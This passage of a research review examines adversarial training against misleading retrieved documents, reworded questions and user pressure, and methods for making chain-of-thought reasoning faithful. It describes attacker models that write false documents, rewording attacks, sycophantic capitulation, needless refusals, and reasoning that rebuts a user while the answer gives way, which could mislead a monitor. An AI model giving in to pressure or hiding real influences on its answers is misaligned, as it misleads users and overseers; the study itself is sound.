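RAAT's allowed set contains only four versions, which makes it narrow but lets a program easily check them all and find the exact worst case. Fang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on 4,500 questions and tested it on 3,000 others. The F1 scores were as follows.

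| Training | Correct passage alone | Most harmful noise | Average of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passages only | 80.31 | 73.08 | 76.50 |
| All four versions, equally | 85.47 | 83.07 | 84.27 |
| RAAT | 87.15 | 85.14 | 86.35 |

Showing the model every kind of noise raised the average score by 7.8 points, and RAAT added another 2.1. Scores also rose on the version without noise, so these gains don't reflect robustness alone. The drop in score under the most harmful noise is a better measure of robustness. It was 7.2 points after training on correct passages only, 2.4 after training on all versions and 2.0 after RAAT. Most of RAAT's lead over training on all versions therefore comes from answering questions better in general. Some of the 7.8-point gain may also come from this, because training on all versions gave the model four examples per question, compared with one when training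 on correct passages only.

It is also unclear how much choosing the worst version contributes. RAAT's average fell to 85.63 without the penalty on the spread and to 85.86 without the extra layer. Fang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, so they report no results for a model trained on the largest loss alone.

The training and test questions came from the same three datasets, and the researchers built the noise for both in the same way, so a good score does not rule out overfitting to those kinds of noise. The same was true of Jia and Liang's first distractor test.

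When RAAT trains with counterfactual noise, one passage gives the right answer and the other gives a false one, so following the documents does not determine which answer to give. The training rewards the answer that is true in the real world, and a model can earn that reward by checking the passages against what it already knows. This is useful if the false passage is an error, but it is not the same as following the documents.

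### An attacker that learns as well

RAAT's passages stay the same while the model changes, so the model never faces an attacker that adjusts to it. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ATM*, trained the attacker too. Their system has two language models. The generator, based on Llama 2 7B, answers questions from a list of documents. The attacker, based on Mistral 7B, writes false documents to put into the list. After some ordinary fine-tuning of the generator, they train in turn:

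1. The attacker reads a question and a retrieved document and writes false documents that resemble it.
2. A program measures how far each false document misleads the generator, using the generator's perplexity on the correct answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a loss of 0.4 becomes about 1.5 and a loss of 1.3 becomes about 3.7.
3. The attacker trains on pairs made of the most and the least misleading document, so that it becomes more likely to write the misleading kind.
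4. The improved attacker writes new false documents, and the program shuffles them in with the retrieved ones.
5. The generator trains to give the correct answer from the mixed list.

Step 5 includes a consistency penalty. For every piece of the correct answer, it compares the generator's probabilities with and without the attack, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The loss is

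$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{consistency}},$$

where $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the loss on the correct answer under attack and $\alpha$ is 0.2.

Zhu and colleagues tested the generator on lists of ten documents, five retrieved and five false ones written by language models it had not trained against. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged here over three question sets.

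| Rounds of adversarial training | False documents by Mixtral 8x7B | By Mixtral 8x22B | By Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 43.7 |
| 1 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 46.1 |
| 2 | 53.8 | 53.0 | 46.9 |
| 3 | 53.1 | 52.9 | 47.6 |

Three rounds of training raised the score by 2.6 to 3.9 points, with little or no gain after the second. The improvement carried over to false documents written by models not used in training, which is better evidence than a test with the training attacker would be. However, the test used the same kind of attack as training, and even after training the generator scored more than five points lower on false documents by Llama 3 70B than on those by the two Mixtral models.

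Results on PopQA, a question set left out of training, were less steady. The score rose from 34.1% to 42.1% after one round, fell to 37.6% after two and ended at 40.2%. These swings are larger than most of the gains in the table.

The consistency penalty seems to matter more than the hostile documents. On Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google, two rounds with the penalty raised the score from 46.3% to 54.2%. Two rounds without it reached only 46.9%, even though the generator was still training on false documents. Too strong a penalty lowered the score, which fell to 41.7% after three rounds with $\alpha$ at 0.5. None of these comparisons keeps the attacker fixed while the generator keeps training, so they do not measure how much the attacker's own learning adds.

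Zhu and colleagues also ran RAAT on the documents written by Mixtral 8x7B. It averaged 51.3%, level with ATM after one round, even though RAAT creates its false passages by swapping a name or number rather than using a language model. On TriviaQA, one of the three question sets, RAAT beat every version of ATM.

### A comparison with randomly chosen documents

Neither RAAT nor ATM is worth the extra effort if much simpler training works as well. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Robust RAG* on four question sets, giving each model a search engine's five top-ranked passages, whatever they contained. Their simplest training method paired each question with one document picked at random from its search results. They also tried using the top-ranked document instead, and they tested RAAT and IRM. IRM resembles RAAT, but it adds up the losses under different document conditions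 and penalises their variance, without singling out the worst case.

The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over the question sets. Ding and colleagues ran RAAT only on the two Llama models.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 34.78 | 29.98 | 32.96 |
| Random document | 41.07 | 48.30 | 39.40 | 40.72 |
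| Top-ranked document | 41.66 | 49.15 | 39.33 | 41.16 |
| RAAT | 40.64 | 44.31 | not run | not run |
| IRM | 46.72 | 46.86 | 37.73 | 40.56 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that adversarial losses help weak models substantially and that stronger models need them less because they already cope with noise. RAAT's averages don't fit the claim about weak models, because even on Llama 2 it did slightly worse than training on random documents. The researchers point to the rise from 2.21% for the untrained model to 40.64% with RAAT, but training on random documents produced a similar rise. Any fine-tuning teaches a model to answer with a short phrase, and exact match counts nothing else as correct.

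Ding and colleagues' view has more support if every question counts equally. The averages instead give each question set equal weight, although WebQuestions has 278 test questions and the other three sets have between 7,405 and 8,837. Counting every question equally, RAAT beats random documents on Llama 2, with 42.5% against 41.2%, mostly because of a clear win on Natural Questions. On Llama 3, it loses, with 43.7% against 47.3%. By either average, RAAT compares worse with random documents on the stronger model, Llama 3. It did worse than random documents on all four sets there, so it was harmful, not just unnecessary. Ding and colleagues suggest that the added constraint interferes with learning from clean and relevant documents. RAAT's penalty creates an incentive to do worse on the easiest version, which could cause this interference, though they did not test it.

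The main evidence that weak models benefit is that IRM beat random documents by 5.7 points on Llama 2. About half of that lead comes from the 278 WebQuestions items. The Qwen models show the opposite trend, with IRM doing worse than random documents on the older model and nearly the same on the newer one.

IRM's lead on Llama 2 also disappeared on unfamiliar question sets. When the researchers trained the model only on the HotpotQA question set, IRM beat random documents on HotpotQA by 34.4% to 30.9%, but the two were within one point of each other on the other three sets.

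Ding and colleagues also measure the gap between the best and worst training methods, which they treat as the benefit of sophisticated training. It shrinks from 15.95% on Llama 2 to 10.92% on Llama 3. But on Llama 3, the gap comes from a simple method, the top-ranked document, scoring 49.15 and beating a sophisticated one, RAAT, which scored 44.31. The gap therefore isn't evidence that sophisticated training still brings a benefit, even a smaller one.

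The experiment does show that RAAT's success on its own benchmark did not carry over to ordinary search results. Fang and colleagues had found that RAAT scored almost nine F1 points higher than training on retrieved passages, but here it scored lower than training on the top-ranked document with both models. One likely reason is that documents from a search engine resemble the test conditions more closely than RAAT's constructed noise does. Simple training may also catch up when it has more examples, and three of the four datasets offer between 79,000 and 90,000 training questions, compared with the 4,500 that Fang and colleagues used.

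These scores measure whether answers are correct, but a model can sometimes answer correctly from memory while ignoring the documents. Better tests of faithfulness use passages that contradict what the model has learned.

### Altered passages and misleading questions

Two projects from 2026 build training data around such conflicts. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) takes questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA and replaces the name, date or number that answers each one with another of the same type throughout the passage. In a passage about Lourdes, for example, the Virgin Mary appears to Kiyomori instead of Saint Bernadette Soubirous. The desired answer is then "Kiyomori", and a model that answers "Saint Bernadette" is relying on its memory.

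*Faithfulness-QA* would train a model to accept a passage with a swapped name, which RAAT's counterfactual noise trains it to reject. A model can learn both behaviors only if it can tell the two situations apart. In RAAT, another passage gives the true answer, whereas in *Faithfulness-QA* the altered passage is the only source. A model trained on just one kind of example could easily learn a cruder rule, such as always trusting its memory or always trusting the passage.

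Ju and colleagues produced 99,094 examples but have not trained a model on them, so the effect on faithfulness is unknown. They chose the replacements at random, without checking which ones made a model fail. The dataset therefore counts as data augmentation here, though a developer could run a model on it and keep the examples the model fails for adversarial fine-tuning.

The quality of the examples is also uncertain. In an audit of 200 examples, all passed four automatic checks, such as whether the new name appears in the passage. But the audit covered only the SQuAD half and did not test whether the text made sense. One printed example places the city of Amritsar in Illinois. In another, the desired answer is "Sri Lanka", but the altered passage still calls the rufiyaa the currency of the Maldives. If the dataset contains the same text, training on that example would teach a model to contradict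 its source.

In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead changed the questions to imitate users with mistaken beliefs. Some questions assume a false fact about a name, and others contain a false claim about history or quantity, such as "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?" A third group adds a sentence on an unrelated subject. None of these changes alters the correct answer.

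They used these questions to train a model that ranks documents, and did not change the answering model. For each question, a larger language model used a given document to try to answer five misleading versions, and the document's score was the share of correct answers. A document that led to four correct answers scored 0.8. The ranking model learned to predict this score so that the system could give the answering model the documents most likely to correct a mistaken user. Because the score is an average, a document can score well even if it always fails on one kind of misleading question, which a worst-case score would not allow.

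With Qwen 3 8B generating the answers, the system got 52.6% of 3,610 misleading questions right, compared with 40.9% for an ordinary ranking model. A ranking model trained on the same misleading questions with a simpler method reached 48.0%, so the data accounted for more of the gain than the new training method.

Liu and colleagues also left out one kind of misleading question at a time, keeping the amount of training the same. Without false-premise questions in training, accuracy on such questions fell from 50.2% to 45.4%. Without the false claims about history and quantity, accuracy on those fell from 53.5% to 45.2%. Results on the other kinds changed much less. Learning to ignore an irrelevant sentence seems to do little to help a system handle a false premise, even though both tasks require the same behaviour. A different language model wrote the test questions for the main results,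 but they belonged to the three kinds used in training, so the main results probably overstate how well the system would handle other kinds of misleading question.

### Worst-case rewording

The granary example at the start changed only the wording of the question, with no false passage or mistaken user. Sharma and colleagues measured how often such rewordings make current models unfaithful. They used two attacks that need only a model's outputs. In PAIR, an attacking model repeatedly rewrites the question, guided by a judge's score for the last answer. SECA keeps several rewordings at a time, generates variations of them, discards those that change the meaning, and continues from those that produced the worst answers. For GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the share of faithful answers was as follows:

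| Question set | Original wording | Under PAIR | Under SECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANAH-v2, general topics | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| FailSafeQA, long financial filings | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| FaithEval, deliberately false passages | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The drop on FaithEval is about twice as large as on the other sets. Its passages contradict common knowledge, much like those of *Faithfulness-QA*, so a model that relies on its own knowledge over the passage will fail there even on the original wording. One passage states that a contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils is a non-infectious disease. After an attack, MiniMax M2.1 called it a "transmissible cancer", which is true but counts as unfaithful to the passage.

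These results limit how far Ding and colleagues' conclusion extends. Stronger models may cope better with noisy documents, but Sharma and colleagues found no general relation between a model's size and its resistance to rewording. On FaithEval, the version of SECA for open models succeeded on 35% of the questions that Llama 3.2 1B had answered faithfully and 61% of those that Llama 3.1 8B had. Sharma and colleagues tested mostly small, fast models and leave open whether larger ones that reason at length fail in the same way.

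Some of the measured failures are refusals. In several of the printed examples, the model replies "Unable to answer based on given passages" to a reworded question that the passage does answer, and the attack counts as a success. That choice is defensible because the reply is false. But the model has not invented anything, and a needless refusal is usually less dangerous than a made-up figure for someone reading a financial filing.

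The share of successes that are refusals or similar responses depends on the attack. For open models, several attacks searched directly for wordings that made the phrase "Unable to answer" more likely. A classifier labelled 56% of the successes from this version of SECA as refusing, hedging or claiming a lack of information. For the version used on GPT-5-mini, the figure was 23% across all models and question sets. If that share also held for GPT-5-mini on FaithEval, about 11 of the 50 correct answers lost per hundred questions would be responses of this kind. Not counting them as errors would raise the score under attack from 0.22 to about 0.33, still less than half of the original 0.72.

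The same classifier labelled each failure for refusal, unsupported content, misreading, bad reasoning and not following the task, and a failure could have several labels. For the version of SECA used on GPT-5-mini, the five shares add up to only 81%, so at least 19% of the failures had no label. Either the categories are incomplete, the classifier missed some problems, or the original judge marked some acceptable answers as unfaithful. Only 11% of the failures were labelled as unsupported content, the category closest to the usual meaning of hallucination.

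Sharma and colleagues did not test adversarial training but list it among the defences to study next. Anyone who uses their attacks for training could pair each refusal with the answer in the passage. This would correct a real error, but a model trained only on such pairs could learn that every passage contains an answer. The training data would also need questions that the passage does not answer, with a refusal as the desired output.

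## Experiments on user pressure and on stated reasoning

A faithful model should keep its correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one without offering evidence, because the question and the facts haven't changed. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested whether models can learn this from their own failures. They used 1,236 yes/no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether a post contains implicit hate speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote messages that argued for the wrong answer and could make up facts.

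Each conversation had up to four rounds of one type of appeal: repetition, logical argument, a claim of expertise, or emotion. The researchers tested each type in seven versions, one plain and six with an added tactic, such as politeness, statistics, or a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that gave the model low self-esteem. After each round, they asked the original question again in a separate prompt that allowed only "Yes" or "No". Robustness is the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct through all four rounds.

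### Training on each model's own failures

Huang and colleagues defined a failure as a question that a model first answered correctly and then got wrong under pressure. Across six models, they collected 4,595 failures with ordinary answers and another 4,902 when they also asked the model to state its confidence. For each model and answer format, they sampled 500 failures, trained on 400 and tested on the other 100, with no question appearing in both sets.

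The table shows robustness with ordinary answers. The system prompt told the untrained model to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments".

| Model | No intervention | System prompt alone | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
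| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

On GPT-4o-mini, the prompt alone gained 34.9 points, compared with 38.5 for fine-tuning. On the larger Llama model, the prompt helped considerably and fine-tuning hardly at all. When the models also had to state their confidence, the prompt beat fine-tuning on four of the six, including Mistral 7B (71.1% to 51.2%). The prompt may be somewhat weaker than these figures suggest, because the paper's detailed results for ordinary answers average about 90% on GPT-4o-mini and 62% on Mistral.

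The Qwen 72B row is the least reliable. Its starting score of 33.1% equals the model's average on the full question set, so the scores before and after training seem to come from different questions. The researchers also tested the trained model only with the plain messages, without the six added tactics. In another table in the paper, the score rises from 40.8% to 71.3%.

Huang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and the five open models with QLoRA, which compresses a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. This makes GPT-4o-mini's result hard to compare with the others. But the difference in method cannot explain why Llama failed to improve, since Mistral gained 43.6 points with QLoRA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the models' earlier training, their architecture or the small number of examples.

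The format of the training examples may also have mattered. Each example put the question and one hostile argument in a single message and asked for an explanation, while the tests used several rounds of argument and a one-word answer. Huang and colleagues chose the one-word check because a model can reject an argument in its reply and still change its answer. The Llama models might therefore have learned to write a rebuttal without learning to keep their answer. The published scores cover only the one-word answers, so they don't show whether this happened.

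The desired outputs all followed one template. For example, one question was whether cradle cap, a scalp condition in babies, can make hair fall out. The correct answer is yes, but the hostile message reassures the parent that it cannot. The desired response gives the correct answer, names the persuasive tactic, states that rhetoric does not change the facts, and repeats the answer. It never examines the argument, so a model could learn to write the same rebuttal to a sound argument.

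None of the tests would have detected this, because no user ever made a true correction. The model always started with the right answer, and the messages always argued for the wrong one. The tests also used the same appeals and tactics as the training, so they do not show whether the models would resist other kinds of pressure.

### Training with a prepared rebuttal

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy under Pressure*, trained models on longer explanations that address the user's claim. Their method, Pressure-Tune, starts from multiple-choice science questions in the ARC-Challenge training set. Each training dialogue contains a question, a correct first answer, and an objection in which the user proposes a randomly chosen wrong option. A stronger model, which is told the correct answer, writes the desired response, explaining why the user's option is wrong and the original answer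 is right. The researchers made 11,190 such dialogues and fine-tuned several small open models on them.

Two tests measure how the models respond to wrong claims. In the first, the user objects to the model's answer and proposes a different, wrong answer, whether or not the model's answer was right. The resistance rate is the share of all these cases in which the model does not adopt the user's proposal. In the second test, the question already contains the wrong claim, for example from a user who says they are a geographer. For this test, the table shows the share of correct answers.

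| Model | Resistance to a later objection, before → after | Accuracy with a wrong claim in the question, before → after | Accuracy without pressure, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.6% → 85.3% | 63.1% → 65.8% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5% → 54.6% | 53.5% → 58.5% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% → 82.9% | 4.9% → 44.6% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.4% → 93.0% | 28.7% → 45.5% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3% → 95.7% | 68.7% → 73.4% | 85.2% |

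Accuracy without pressure changed by about one point or less on four of these models and fell by 3.5 points on Llama 3.1. The gains against later objections are large but carry over only partly to wrong claims in the question. After training, Qwen3 1.7B almost never adopted a wrong answer from a later objection, but a wrong claim in the question still cut its accuracy from 76.0% to 45.5%. All the training dialogues put the objection after the first answer, so the model seems to have learned partly to resist that form of dialogue, which is a mild case of overfitting to the attack.

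Llama models also learned to resist pressure with Pressure-Tune. Llama 3 8B's score against later objections, for instance, rose from 0.7% to 60.3%. Pressure-Tune used different tests and different Llama models from the two that Huang and colleagues trained. It also used 28 times as many training examples, explained the error in each one, and trained on dialogues that resembled the main test. Any of these differences could account for the better result.

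### A model that never changes its mind

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Pressure-Tune preserves "responsiveness to valid user feedback", but they did not measure it. The user is wrong in every training dialogue and every test. Even when the model's first answer is wrong, the user proposes a different wrong answer, so a model that ignored every objection would score 100% for resistance.

To see what this hides, suppose three models give the same answers to 100 questions and get 80 right. The user objects to every answer, suggesting a wrong answer when the model was right and the right answer when it was wrong. The three models could then end up as follows.

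| Response to objections | Correct answers kept, out of 80 | True corrections accepted, out of 20 | Correct answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Always agrees with the user | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Considers each objection | 72 | 14 | 86 |

A test of resistance alone uses only the first column of numbers, so the stubborn model scores 100% and the third model 90%, although the third model ends with more correct answers. The 98.6% that GPT-4o-mini reached in the experiment by Huang and colleagues has the same problem, because a model could reach that score either by learning to judge arguments or by learning to ignore them.

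Training can cause a model to ignore valid objections, as well as hide that it does so. If every objection in the training data is wrong, ignoring objections is the simplest rule that fits the data. To keep that rule from fitting, a developer would need to include dialogues in which the model's first answer is wrong, the user corrects it, and the model is trained to accept the correction.

### Rewarding resistance and responsiveness separately

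Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, define the two abilities separately. Let $Q$ be a question, $C$ and $C'$ two pieces of evidence that support opposite answers, and $P$ a statement that puts pressure on the model. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model's distribution over responses, and $\emptyset$ means no pressure. Pressure independence requires

$$\pi(\cdot\mid P,C,Q)=\pi(\cdot\mid \emptyset,C,Q),$$

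so adding the pressure should make no difference. Evidence responsiveness requires

$$\pi(\cdot\mid P,C,Q)\neq\pi(\cdot\mid P,C',Q),$$

so changing the evidence should make a difference. A model that always gives the same answer meets the first condition and fails the second. The first condition is also the aim of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without an irrelevant cue.

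The researchers built 800 groups of examples around questions in mathematics, physics, politics and general opinion. One question is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. The model sees one of two pieces of evidence, either a Finnish trial in which recipients kept working and felt better or estimates of high costs and reduced work. The user always favours a basic income, but speaks as a student, an experienced economist or a Nobel laureate to vary the pressure on the model. Combining the three levels of pressure with the two pieces of evidence gives six prompts. The evidence supports the user in three of them, and in the other three the model has to contradict the user to follow the evidence.

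Training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and a program gives each one a reward. The program then turns each reward into a relative score by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the four rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the average is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the relative scores are about −1.0, −0.3, −0.3 and +1.7. Training makes the last response more likely and the others less likely. If all four responses earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

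For questions in mathematics and physics, the reward is

$$R=\alpha R_q+\beta R_c+\gamma R_p+\varepsilon R_{\text{pos}}-\delta R_g,$$

where the Greek letters are fixed weights. To compute the terms, a small language model estimates whether one text entails or contradicts another. The main point of comparison is the response that the original model gave to the same question and evidence without pressure.

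- $R_p$ rewards a response for not contradicting the pressure-free one.
- $R_c$ rewards it for following from the pressure-free one, which depends on the evidence supplied.
- $R_{\text{pos}}$ applies only when the evidence opposes the user, and rewards the response for taking the side of the evidence.
- $R_g$ is a penalty for hedging and for agreeing with the user's opinion.
- $R_q$ has the same formula as $R_c$ and gives extra weight to correctness in mathematics and physics.

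For questions of opinion, the reward omits $R_q$ and adds its weight to $R_p$.

The penalty $R_g$ works against the other terms when the user is right, because it applies to agreement with the user in all six prompts, including the three in which the evidence supports the user's opinion. In those three, $R_c$ rewards the agreement that $R_g$ penalises. The result depends on the weights, but the penalty brings back some of the bias against users that the two definitions were meant to avoid.

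Mohsin and colleagues measured how often a model's response under pressure stayed consistent with its pressure-free response. After training, the average rate across seven models rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinions. The models had little room to improve because they rarely gave way to this kind of pressure before training.

The evidence on responsiveness is harder to interpret. The main score measures how strongly a model's responses to opposite evidence contradict each other. On Llama 3.1 8B, training raised this score from 0.30 to 0.42, but it was 0.24 after training without $R_{\text{pos}}$. Removing $R_p$ left the score at 0.41 but made the responses drift about five times as far under pressure. These results may support the idea that responsiveness and resistance to pressure depend on separate rewards.

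The paper defines the responsiveness score in two incompatible ways. The main text defines it as an average of probabilities, which cannot be negative, but one table gives −0.78 for a model partway through training. The appendix describes the same score as a correlation, which can be negative. The appendix also treats a high value on a related score as a sign that the model is ignoring the evidence, while the main text treats it as a sign that the model is following the evidence. Until someone resolves these inconsistencies, the numbers are weak evidence that training made the models more responsive.

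Results were more encouraging on SycophancyEval, an existing benchmark that includes questions with a wrong answer suggested in the prompt. The training data contained no prompts that applied pressure in this way, yet the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 16 to 17 points on five models. On Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, so the trained model still gave sycophantic answers more than half the time. Training didn't help when users stressed their emotional investment in an opinion. In a separate test of Llama 3.1, consistency under that pressure went from 93.4% to 93.1%.

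In all of these tests, the evidence comes with the question. Mohsin and colleagues did not test cases where a user corrects the model's earlier answer and gives a good reason, which is how users usually make valid corrections.

### Reasoning that admits what influenced the answer

A model that gives in to user pressure can at least disclose this in its output. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and developers increasingly check it for problems.

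In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train models to mention in their chain of thought any hint that changed their answer. Their five-step method relies on the idea that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict how the model would respond to a different input.

1. A program adds a cue to a question with two possible answers, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours one of them. It also keeps the question without the cue.
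2. The model answers both versions and writes out its reasoning.
3. A second language model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer for the version with the cue. It then predicts the model's answer to the version without the cue. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state how the cue affected the answer. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that lets the simulator predict correctly.
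5. The model trains on the faithful reasoning as a good example and on the unfaithful reasoning as a bad one. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat for up to six rounds.

The loss in step 5 is, apart from a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite,

$$L=-R\,\log p_\theta(r^+,y^+\mid x)\;-\;\lambda R\,\log\!\big(1-p_\theta(r^-,y^-\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r^+$ and $y^+$ are the faithful reasoning and its answer, and $r^-$ and $y^-$ are the unfaithful ones. The first term makes the faithful example more probable, and the second makes the unfaithful one less probable. Hase and Potts set $\lambda$ to 0.4, which gives the unfaithful examples less influence. The weight $R$ is larger when the reasoning changes the simulator's prediction from what it would be with the answer alone.

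A model could pass part of this test by claiming that every cue influenced it. Hase and Potts therefore combine two rates. Recall is the share of truly influenced answers for which the simulator detects the influence, and the false positive rate is the share of uninfluenced answers for which it wrongly reports one. The combined score is

$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{recall}\times(1-\text{false positive rate})}.$$

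Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, raised its recall from 12% to 87% on a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, while keeping the false positive rate below 3%. At a false positive rate of exactly 3%, G-mean would rise from 34% to 92%. Across four sets of questions, G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points.

The improvement carried over to cues held out of training, on which Qwen3 235B's score rose from 35% to 70%. gpt-oss-120b scored 81% on unseen cues after training with rewritten reasoning, compared with about 67% after reinforcement learning without rewriting. Prompting was much less effective here than in the experiments on holding an answer. Even a prompt that explained the whole test raised Qwen3 235B's score by only 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

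### When the reasoning resists and the answer gives way

This training doesn't aim to make models less sycophantic. One test question asks whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving. The user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's view but gave other reasons for answering no. After training, the model reasoned that most people would judge the act unacceptable and that it would answer yes. It then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no.

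In this example, the model resists the pressure in its reasoning but gives in to it in its answer. Huang and colleagues would count this as a failure, while Hase and Potts count it as a success because the model reveals what changed its answer. Someone who reads only the answer is no better off than before, but a person or program that monitors the reasoning can now catch the problem.

If developers check only the reasoning, they might miss a model that writes a convincing rebuttal of the user's answer and then gives that answer anyway, without explaining why. Huang and colleagues tested the answer separately because of this risk. Training on rebuttals alone could increase the risk by improving the text that a monitor reads without changing the model's answer.

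Rewarding models for admitting influence can also teach them to follow cues more often. This can happen when examples in which a cue changed the answer get a large weight, because reasoning is most useful to the simulator on those examples. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the rate of influence roughly constant in large models. They found that training usually lowered accuracy by one or two points.

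### Where the training failed to generalise

Some cues argue against an answer rather than for one, such as a comment in the prompt that marks an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts call these dissuading cues. On Qwen3 235B, training raised G-mean from 34% to 72% for persuading cues but only from 53% to 57% for dissuading ones.

The experiment trained the model on four dissuading cues and tested it on the same four with new questions. The model fitted the training examples perfectly but still did little better on the new ones. This is a more serious failure than being unable to generalize from persuading cues to dissuading cues, which is how the paper's summary could be read. Adding the missing kind of example to the training data is the obvious remedy for overfitting to one kind of attack, but it did not work here. Hase and Potts suspect that the models have trouble with negation, because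 the cues that failed all relied on it.

Gains were also small when the second version of a question differed in a less predictable way. Here, a language model wrote a related question, such as one about the least likely option instead of the most likely one. Training raised the simulator's accuracy by about two points at best, and it didn't help on general-knowledge questions. On two of the four other sets of questions, the gain came from changes in the trained model's answers, not from better reasoning.

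A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. They moved the cue from the question the model had to explain to the question the simulator had to predict. The model then had to guess which of six possible cues to discuss, and it often guessed wrong. Learning to mention a visible hint is easier than learning to describe everything that would change an answer. The large gains with cues therefore show that models can learn to report a particular kind of influence, which is narrower than giving all the real reasons for an answer.

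### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

Even if the reasoning mentions the right influences, the model may have settled on its answer without using it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, define faithful reasoning as reasoning that carries all of the question's influence on the answer. With $z$ for the question, $x$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer, the condition is

$$p(y\mid z,x)=p(y\mid x).$$

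Once the reasoning is fixed, the question should make no further difference. CASE encourages this with ordinary examples and three kinds of altered ones:

- The question stays the same, but a stronger model writes reasoning that leads to a different answer. The desired output is the new answer.
- The question gains a misleading hint, but the reasoning and the desired answer stay the same.
- The question disappears, and the model has to give the answer from the reasoning alone.

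On the altered examples, the model trains only on the answer, so it does not learn to write the false reasoning. When the trained model is in use, CASE also masks the question while the model writes its answer, but leaves the reasoning and any answer options visible.

Wang and colleagues combined four tests into a score from 0 to 1. One test replaces the reasoning with dots and checks whether the answer changes. Another cuts the reasoning short. A third swaps in different reasoning, and the fourth swaps in a different question. On easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored as follows.

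| Version | Combined faithfulness score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.165 | 92.2% |
| Training alone | 0.217 | 94.6% |
| Mask alone | 0.627 | 93.4% |
| Training and mask | 0.646 | 94.4% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the mask, which requires no training. In the original model, replacing the reasoning with dots changed only 4.2% of answers, because the model could usually answer an easy question directly. With the mask alone, the figure was 61.0%. Part of that higher score is guaranteed by the mask's design, because a model without access to the question has little information left to answer from once the reasoning is gone.

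The mask works less well when it has to leave more of the question visible, as with true/false questions, where the model needs to see the statement it is judging. In this format, swapping the question changed 48.0% of Llama's answers under CASE, compared with 38.2% for the original model, although the combined score still rose.

CASE and counterfactual simulation training target different kinds of faithful reasoning, and a model can have one without the other. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to write one-sided reasoning that never mentions the professor, and the answer follows from that reasoning. This meets the condition in CASE because all the influence passes through the reasoning, but a reader could not tell that the model would have answered differently without the opinion. Conversely, a model could credit the professor in its reasoning but have chosen its answer before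 writing any reasoning. A developer who wants stated reasons to match real ones needs to test for both kinds of faithfulness.

### Found failures and constructed cases

Only some of these methods select inputs because the model fails on them. The others train on cases their designers expected to be difficult.

| Method | How it chooses difficult cases | Uses the trained model's own failures |
|---|---|---|
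| Huang and colleagues | Applies 28 combinations of appeal and tactic and keeps questions on which the model gives way | Yes, in one round |
| Pressure-Tune | Has the user propose a random wrong option | No |
| Reward decomposition | Combines three fixed levels of pressure with two opposing pieces of evidence | No |
| Counterfactual simulation training, with cues | Adds a cue from a fixed list and looks for reasoning that misleads the simulator | Yes, in repeated rounds |
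| Counterfactual simulation training, with related questions | Keeps questions on which the simulator disagrees with the model | Partly |
| CASE | Alters the question or the reasoning in three fixed ways | No |

Huang and colleagues come closest to adversarial fine-tuning in the strict sense, but they did not attack the trained models again to find new failures. Counterfactual simulation training is iterative, but it uses the same cues each time, so it searches for new failures in the model's reasoning and not for new inputs that cause them. Reinforcement learning in the reward decomposition likewise explores different responses to a fixed set of prompts. None of the methods has an attacker that learns, and Pressure-Tune and CASE do not even select the worst of several versions, as RAAT does with four.

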